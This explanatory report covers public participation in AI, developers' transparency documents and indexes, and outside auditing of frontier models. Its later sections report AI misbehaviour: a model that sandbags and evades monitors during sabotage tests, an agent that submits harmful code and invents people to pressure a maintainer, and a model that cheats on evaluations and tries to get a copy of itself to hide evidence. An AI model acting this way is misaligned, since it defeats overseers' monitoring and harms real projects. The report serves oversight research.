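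In New Zealand, a community kept control of the data instead. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, asked people to record themselves reading phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language. In ten days, about 2,500 people gave it about 310 hours of speech, which it used to train speech recognition. According to Mozilla's report, the broadcaster's licence was written to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them. The licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the data without claiming to own it, and outsiders need its permission to use the data, which depends on whether the use benefits Māori.

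Speakers could decide whether to contribute, and their community's own institution decides who may build on the result. An individual speaker presumably can't veto each use, and neither the speakers nor Te Hiku can control how large companies use Māori speech they collect elsewhere. The licence also prevents a researcher abroad with a harmless project from simply downloading the recordings, and a model released under similar terms would fail the Open Source AI Definition.

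Te Hiku accepts this because it expects companies with more money and computing power to gain most from data that is free to all, and perhaps to sell the language back to its speakers. The objection is serious because open licences give everyone the same freedom, but those who already have the most resources are often best able to use it. Smith and colleagues cite Indigenous, feminist and postcolonial scholars who argue that calling something "open" also limits whose participation and knowledge count. The Māori project is less open than DeepSeek's V4 by the usual definitions, but the people whose speech it uses have far more control over it than the writers of V4's training text have over V4.

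### Telling influence from a show

An organisation can consult people without letting them change its plans. Sherry Arnstein, a specialist in urban policy, described this in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She placed consultation on the middle rungs of her ladder, which she called tokenism, because people may speak without any assurance that officials will act on their views. People can negotiate, hold a majority or take charge only on the upper rungs. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues apply a similar criticism to AI and warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses unpaid or powerless contributors to make a product look legitimate.

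The best sign that participants had influence is a decision that would have been different without them. The organisation must therefore consult them before it decides. A company that invites comments on a model's values a week before launch can't retrain the model from scratch, so participants can affect little more than the wording of a policy. BigScience asked about languages before it had assembled its data, and its list of languages grew because of the responses.

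It also matters who chose the participants and whether they could refuse. Advisers whom a developer picks, pays and can dismiss may give honest advice but have little power when it is unwelcome. Te Hiku's speakers could have prevented the model from being built by withholding their recordings. People whose text is already in a web crawl have no such bargaining power unless the developer honours objections, as the Swiss team did.

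An outsider can check whether the organisation published a record of what people asked for, what it changed and why it rejected the rest. Without such a record, a quote from a satisfied participant proves very little. A written commitment should also cover the next version of the model, because an organisation that follows its advisers once can ignore them a year later.

Even a sincere consultation can be limited to minor questions. Smith and colleagues distinguish between the power to define openness, the power to control computing and other infrastructure, and the power to build values into a model. A company that lets the public vote on how a chatbot should discuss politics shares some of its power over the model's values. If the company still decides alone whether to train a more dangerous model, who may use it and whether to publish the weights, the public has very little say beyond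 how the chatbot behaves.

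## What developers disclose about their models

People can influence a developer's decisions only if they know what the developer built and how it tested the model. Nearly everything outsiders know about a frontier model comes from documents the developer wrote.

### The documents in use

Five kinds of document cover most of what a developer should tell the public.

| Document | What it should contain | Main readers | When it should appear |
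|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Size, design, intended uses, test scores, known weaknesses, licence | People who build on the model | With the model |
| System card | Dangerous abilities, safety tests, safeguards and how well they work, including filters outside the model | Business customers, researchers, security teams, officials | On the day of release, or before it if the weights will be public |
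| Data documentation | Sources, amount, languages, collection dates, filtering, ways to opt out | Researchers, rights holders, people whose data the developer used | With the model, and again when the data change |
| Usage policy | Permitted and forbidden uses, how the developer detects violations and what it does about them | Users and the businesses that serve them | Before anyone has to accept it |
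| Incident report | What happened, whom it affected, the cause, and what the developer changed | People affected, defenders, other developers | A warning at once, and a full account after the repair |

A system card matters most before an open-weight release. If the developer publishes it a few days before the weights, outsiders can still point out a missing test or a worrying result. Same-day publication only lets them learn what the developer has already done.

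These documents also need updating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out with the model on 3 September, and by the end of the month OpenAI had listed six changes to the card. One corrected the model's scores on a health test that the company had run with a wrong setting. Because OpenAI dated and described each change, a hospital that had relied on the first scores could learn that they were wrong.

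### How the Transparency Index works

The most systematic check on these documents is an index that researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton began in 2023. For its third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no criterion for whether the company has disclosed a specific piece of information about its flagship model. "Foundation model" is the researchers' term for a general-purpose model that others can build on. The indicators fall into three groups:

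- 34 "upstream" indicators cover the resources used to make the model, such as data, labour, computing power, energy and money.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model and its release, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and for what, how the company enforces its policies, and whether it reports incidents.

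The team asked 23 companies to write reports that addressed every indicator. Seven agreed, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. An AI agent helped with the search, and for five of those six companies, the researchers missed more information than the agent did. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its findings.

Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its draft scores and the reasons for them, and had a week to send a first response. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators and gained almost 10 points.

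A company's score therefore depends partly on its effort. A company that writes its own report can use it to publish information for the first time, and the seven that wrote one scored about twice as high on average as the other six. Anthropic still came fourth without writing a report, though it responded to its draft scores.

Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals. A company that says it collected no new data from human workers gets the points allotted for describing such workers' instructions and pay. One that doesn't know its energy use can get the point by explaining what information it lacks and why. The index also can't establish whether a company's answers are true.

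### How IBM passed an indicator that OpenAI failed

The first indicator is the question, "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" The criterion lists seven possible answers: existing public datasets, web crawling, data from the company's own products, licensed data, new data made by people, data generated by models, and anything else.

In the *IBM Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, IBM says it obtained data for its Granite models by using public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data from other organisations and generating data with models. This counts as sufficient disclosure because readers can tell which methods IBM used and which it didn't.

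Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for disclosing how it obtained the data for its model o3. The company's answer, taken from its system card, mentions "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". The scorers found the exact methods unclear. OpenAI could have crawled the public pages itself or downloaded someone else's collection, and the answer doesn't mention data generated by models. OpenAI did earn the point for the third indicator by naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it.

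Some answers give readers enough to check a figure. IBM says that it trained Granite 3.0 8B for 832,102 processor-hours, at a measured rate of 6.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per processor-hour. Multiplying the two gives

832,102 × 6.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> ≈ 5.66 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations,

which is the total Stanford CRFM lists. An expert who doubts the total can ask whether the processors could have reached that speed.

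### The 2025 results

| Company | Model | Weights public? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 |
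| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | No | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

The mean score in 2025 was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2025 score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the indicators changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, whereas 55 of the 2025 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues also made some criteria stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for any clear description of several abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

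The set of companies in the index also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered for the first time, and all four scored well below the mean. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports, down from 74% in 2024. The nine companies that appear in both editions lost only five or six points on average, but their results varied widely. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37.

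Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it used 1.2 trillion tokens of training data, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. It had also said that it enforced its usage policy for GPT-4 through automated checks, human reviewers, warnings and bans, but the system card for o3 was much vaguer about enforcement. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4.

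Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15% of the available points on average. They earned 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power and 29% for impact, which covers topics such as the number of users and the largest government contracts. But they earned 69% for usage policies, which are easy to publish and which companies need anyway before they can ban users for violating them.

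Developers also published more about abilities than about risks. Twelve of the 13 companies reported tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so buyers can't tell which scores are inflated.

#### Open weights and transparency

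The five open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference, and the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. Without the three highest-scoring companies in the table, open and closed developers both average 30.

The weights reveal a model's size and design, and all three developers scored well on basic model information. They disclosed how much training data they used, but not the mix of languages or subjects. DeepSeek and Alibaba earned no points for usage data or impact. They can't monitor private copies, but both also offer hosted services, so they must know a good deal about how people use those.

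IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a model into a product and so ask more questions before they buy. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure is largely a company's own choice. Nothing prevents a company from disclosing a great deal, but IBM spent about $10 million on its 8-billion-parameter Granite model, and a company that spends vastly more on a frontier model has more valuable secrets to protect. The developers of the models that probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

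Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced these results on 9 December 2025. No newer edition appears to have come out, so the latest scores describe the models the companies chose as their flagships in May 2025.

### What recent system cards reveal and leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish a lot about safety, including unfavorable results. The GPT-6 Astra card rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical" and warns that the model's reasoning is harder for OpenAI to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without monitors detecting it. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

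OpenAI adds that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI cautions in the card that the model may recognise when it is being tested. This disclosure gives security teams a reason not to rely only on reading the model's reasoning to monitor its behaviour.

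The same card describes Astra's training data in one sentence. It states that the model was "trained on diverse datasets and filtered through our data processing pipeline", partly to reduce personal information. This is less specific than the o3 sentence that failed the first indicator, which listed the internet, partners, users and trainers as sources.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form that EU law requires, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. It also discloses that OpenAI may have used people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings, and that the company generated data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

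This would probably be enough to pass the first indicator today. Wan and colleagues had matched their data indicators to the EU form and expected the requirement to improve disclosure. But the disclosure would not be enough for many of the other indicators. "More than 10 trillion" tokens could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion, while DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its V4 models. The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists types of website, such as "legal and government resources". It doesn't name any of its data partners. It also dates its crawled data from March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and doesn't say who collected the earliest pages.

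OpenAI said at the launch that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. To estimate the total computing power, an outsider would also need to know the type of processor and how long the training took.

In its 319-page June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model had become worse in some ways at responding to people who talk about suicide and self-harm. The company had largely dealt with this by changing the instructions the model receives on claude.ai. A business building its own app on the model doesn't get those instructions and may have to write its own.

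Anthropic also disclosed in the card that it had made Claude less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, for example at designing the systems that train them. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* because users would not see when the restriction was affecting their answers. Publishing the restriction was better than keeping it secret, but a researcher who got a poor answer still couldn't tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had held it back. A notice in the conversation would have helped that researcher more than a paragraph in a very long document.

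Few people read such a document from beginning to end. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is by a reviewer who regularly reads new system cards in detail, but who admits to skipping parts of this one. Readers may also need more than one card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and the basis for that judgement is in the earlier card.

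OpenAI published the main findings about Astra on a separate web page, *Safety overview* (2026), on the same day as the full card. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic links to a redacted version of its August risk report, so readers can see at least part of the reasoning behind the company's conclusions.

### What different readers need

A thorough system card can still be useless to most of the model's users. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 ordinary users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI or put it into products, and 56 people who work on AI policy. Participants rated the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as citations, privacy terms and independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used provided each one. Some of the ordinary users also took part in a group discussion.

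Ordinary users, builders and policymakers all mainly wanted to know that answers were accurate and that their personal data were safe. But only 28% of ordinary users thought current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

To find the largest unmet needs, the researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the information was available. The average gap was 35 points for ordinary users and roughly half that for builders. The largest gap for ordinary users, 55 points, was in information about how confident the system is in its answer. The gap for this information was also among the largest for the other two groups.

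The information people needed also depended on what they were doing. In a simple low-stakes task, 12% of ordinary users put a statement of the tool's limits among the three most useful kinds of information, compared with 44% when the question was about health. Builders who had to choose between models became more interested in details such as training data and audits.

Only 29% of ordinary users had heard of or used a system card, compared with 73% of builders. Ordinary users who knew about system cards also found them less useful than builders did. Smith and colleagues see this as a sign of power, since the people who design these documents share the builders' technical knowledge.

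The survey measured what people thought was available, which may differ from what companies provide. For example, 80% of builders said privacy information was available, but only 66% of ordinary users did, although many people in both groups must have used the same products. The researchers also left out people who answered "I don't know", as 121 of the 400 participants did about independent audits. The gap combines an opinion about importance with a count of yes answers, so it is more useful for comparing groups than on its own, where a difference of 35 points has no obvious meaning.

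Even so, the study suggests that longer system cards won't help ordinary users much. If people can't find information that already exists, a developer should put it where they need it. A chatbot that answers a medical question could show its sources and warn about its limits beside the answer, while the full test results stay in the system card for hospitals deciding whether to buy the chatbot.

The sample limits how far these results apply. Only 12 participants came from low-income or lower-middle-income countries, and the researchers recruited most of the policymakers through personal contacts. People who take online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than the average user, so awareness of system cards among the general public may be lower than 29%.

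### Which reasons for withholding hold up

Companies give security, trade secrets and privacy as reasons for withholding information, and the risk of lawsuits is probably another. Each reason applies more to some kinds of information than to others.

| Information | Could it help a misuser? | Other reasons to withhold it | What a developer could still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of crawled websites | A little, by showing where to plant false or malicious text | Copyright claims | The largest sources, once training has ended |
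| Amount of data and mix of languages | No | Competition | Rounded figures |
| Computing power, energy and cost | Hardly | Competition | Rounded totals and how the developer estimated them |
| Detailed design of a closed model | Possibly, by making it easier to copy or attack | Competition | A general description |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | A little, by showing which model to choose | Lawsuits, reputation | The scores and their margins of error |
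| Prompts that defeat the safeguards | Yes | None needed | How many attacks succeeded |
| Exact rules of filters and monitors | Yes | None needed | How often they miss misuse or block harmless requests |
| Protection of the weights | Yes, if it is detailed | None needed | The general measures |
| How people use the model | No, if the figures are totals | Privacy, competition | Totals by purpose and region |
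| An unrepaired flaw | Yes | Reputation, lawsuits | A warning to those affected, with details after the repair |

Security is a good reason to withhold working attacks and the exact rules of a filter. OpenAI can report that Astra sometimes evades its monitors without publishing the instructions that caused it to do so. But security is a weak reason to withhold most of the information that companies disclose least. For example, knowing how much electricity Anthropic used to train Claude would not help a criminal get it to write malware.

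Companies disclose more about how they protect their model weights, even though security would be a better reason for withholding information there. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, gave enough information to earn the point for weight protection. Wan and colleagues think a company can describe its measures at this level of detail with little or no loss of security.

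Google gave the index's researchers a more specific security argument, that people who know its data sources could poison them by planting harmful material for a future model to learn. This is possible, and it may justify not naming a small website that anyone can edit. But IBM names its main data sources, and it is well known that developers train on the public web. The risk also doesn't explain why a company would withhold the amount of data or the share in each language.

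Google argued that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and, combined with other information, let "bad actors triangulate" details of its methods. The concern about competitors is stronger. A rival planning its own model might learn something from the total, but acting on it would take enormous resources, which few criminals have. OpenAI announced its 100,000 processors when the number helped promote Astra, so companies evidently don't treat every such figure as a vital secret.

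Trade secrets are a legitimate concern. A company that spent months finding the best mixture of training data has little reason to share it with competitors. But the secret loses value as newer models replace the old one, so the company could publish the details a year or two later. Anthropic didn't distinguish between recent and older secrets in its answers to the index. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its "competitive advantages and intellectual property".

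Google also said that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects. That is a reason to explain the method, since a company that knows its computing total can make a rough estimate. Stanford CRFM gives companies an invented example, a model that takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train on processors that perform 3.74 × 10<sup>21</sup> per megawatt-hour:

5 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 3.74 × 10<sup>21</sup> ≈ 13,400 megawatt-hours.

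Training this model would emit about 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming 0.375 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Meta published an estimate of 1,999 tonnes for training Llama 4.

Lawsuits probably explain much of developers' silence about their training data. Authors and publishers have sued several developers for copyright infringement, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case. A company's lawyers will naturally advise it not to list the books it used. But authors need that list to find out whether they have a claim, so avoiding lawsuits is a bad reason for secrecy from the public's point of view.

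Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from publishing risk tests, because a victim could use the results to show that the company knew about a danger. If so, the companies that test most carefully take on the most legal risk. Rules that require every developer to publish its results would at least remove the advantage of withholding them.

Privacy is a strong reason not to publish people's conversations or medical records, but a company can still describe them. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations with Claude that shows what people use it for without identifying them. Privacy can also be a reason to disclose more. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not explain whether deleting a user's data on request also removes it from the training data.

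## Giving outside researchers and auditors access

A developer with good reason to withhold information from the public can still show it to an outsider, who checks it and publishes a conclusion. Without such checks, the public has to trust the system card, even though the developer chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to include.

Developers can also make honest mistakes, as OpenAI did about its models' hacking ability. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts, and that safety staff may face pressure to test less or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They cite cases where British and American government testers found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

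### What each kind of access makes possible

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three main kinds of access. With "black-box" access, an auditor only sends requests and reads answers. "White-box" access opens up the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed it. In practice, these divide further:

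| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | How the product answers, including when someone tries to trick it | Whether the model or a filter refused; abilities behind the safeguards |
| Use with safeguards off | Dangerous abilities that filters normally block | How well the safeguards work |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training brings back harmful behaviour | What happens inside the model |
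| Internal states | What the model registers about a request or a user | How the developer trained it |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above except the developer's filters, on a version that nobody else can change | Training data, and the monitoring around a hosted service |
| Training data and records | Harmful, personal or copyrighted material; overlap with published tests | How the finished model behaves |
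| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whatever nobody recorded or mentioned |

Black-box tests can prove that a model has a flaw but not that it lacks one, because nobody can try every possible request. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. An auditor could pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the answers, but even if they matched, the next question might produce a difference. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity can train a small program to predict the user's politics from it. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. This is stronger evidence, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and a poor program could miss information that the model uses.

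White-box access also makes attacks more efficient, because an auditor can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request would make a harmful answer more likely. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by first working them out on an open model. Access to data reveals other problems. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

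*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the audited system, works with any model design, and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since an auditor who studied only weights and documents could miss how a filter changes the final answer.

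Auditors also have to report which safeguards were on. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that a score measured without Anthropic's classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score measured with them can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. A business choosing a model needs the score with classifiers, and someone estimating the damage from a leak needs the score without them.

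### Whether deeper access is too dangerous

Developers worry that deeper access could expose their trade secrets or let someone steal the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study weights without taking them away. An auditor can run an analysis on the developer's servers through a research API and receive only the results. Auditors can also write tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For fuller access, they can work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws can penalise leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

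Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk to roughly the level that a developer's own employees pose, since competitors regularly try to recruit those employees. This argument is persuasive for a few auditors on site. Remote access is harder to secure because some kinds of output would let a user reconstruct the weights, and nobody has yet designed a research API that is flexible, comprehensive and secure. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of protected evaluations with Anthropic and AISI, but it used only small systems that were not in production.

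The tests can also cause harm. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes cyber tests in which AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5, across 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards. In one run, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people who urged its maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and tightened containment. The incident is a good reason to isolate models during such tests, but not to leave testing to developers, since the Hugging Face intrusion began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

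### Protecting people who test without an invitation

Most researchers test models as ordinary customers. To learn whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which the company's terms of service usually forbid. The company can then close the account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. It also describes researchers who choose less sensitive topics or share their findings only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions with colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

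Longpre and colleagues ask companies to commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow published rules for disclosing flaws. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Because an attacker could pose as a researcher, the company could let trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts, or it could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The first option is better for the company's critics, because the company no longer decides whose research deserves protection. However, that option would still need a way to include researchers who aren't backed by a well-known institution.

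Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) proposes a system based on practice in software security. Researchers would use a standard form to describe a flaw and how to reproduce it. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs and include a legal safe harbour. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

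Safe harbours were still not general practice in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues listed them among the steps that developers and governments should take. The vetted programmes for cyber defenders are not a substitute, because approval is for using a model for security work and Anthropic can withdraw it.

### A proposal for auditing whole companies

A safe harbour helps many people test a public product, but it doesn't let them see anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors with deep access check both the company's claims and its practices. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of its best-known product could miss a riskier internal model or poor protection of the weights. Each audit would state one of four AI Assurance Levels:

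| Level | Typical length | What auditors would see | What they could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, past incidents, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | $1 million or more |
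| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible but thought heavy investment might make them possible in 2027. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

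At the lower levels, auditors would still have to trust much of what the company told them. A company that wanted to hide a dangerous model could probably do so at level 1. An audit's conclusions would also expire when the company changed something important, such as a filter or the tools a model can use. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

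To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and audit firms from depending heavily on one client. Firms would disclose their financial ties, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Fees could not depend on the audit's result. An auditor may still be lenient in the hope of further work. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would therefore have to pay for the audit. A supervisory body like the one that oversees auditors of listed American companies could inspect the audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

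The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already test models and could gain work from the plan. Their testing work gives them expertise, but their possible gain is a reason to put other people in charge of the supervisory body. The plan also concentrates on closed models.

### Outside testing in 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers had only public access at the end of 2025, and even those with early access rarely had more than a few weeks. Low request limits slowed them down, and developers sometimes changed a model during a test, which invalidated earlier results. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the testers' questions. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them.

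Some testers gained much better access in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR (2026) also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol around its release in June. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees began working inside Anthropic in October, with company equipment and access to internal tools.

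| What METR examined | Access | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Internal agents at four companies, 16 February to 16 March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning; non-public facts about use and monitoring | No company could veto the report, but each could withhold its own confidential facts or leave the project silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model and a "railfree" version through an API; unedited reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
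| Acceleration of AI research at Anthropic, October | High access to non-public information | METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |

METR concluded from the four-company study that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how readily it challenged their redactions. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

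Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions.

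The first results were less open than that suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may be a fair reason, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts can't check whether METR chose the right one. The right to disclose the redactions was still valuable because it let readers know that the published evidence is incomplete.

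OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling what it promised the White House.

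Government testers can lose access too. Ticong reports that by September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers access to models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, and that it changed its defences in response to their findings. A year later, it released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test it first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported a second such case within a month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. It is unclear whether this request explains the decision about Mythos 5.1.

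The US government reversed its position in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, yet its access depends on foreign companies and a foreign government.

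### What METR could establish about GPT-5.6 Sol

Developers often reduce an outside test to a sentence in the system card. In the summary of its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low and adds that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Readers can't tell from this how strong METR's evidence was. METR's own post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful comparison because METR's main measurement of that model failed.

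METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
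|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but the test showed that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted only the cheating it detected, so the true rate could be higher.

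METR also concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The failed measurement could not support this conclusion by itself, so METR relied on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it is not fully independent of the company's claims.

The test was least able to show whether Sol was hiding more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these, because OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch worse behaviour too. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model appeared to misbehave less, because that model might only be better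 at avoiding detection. To tell the difference, testers would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a conventional pre-release test doesn't provide.

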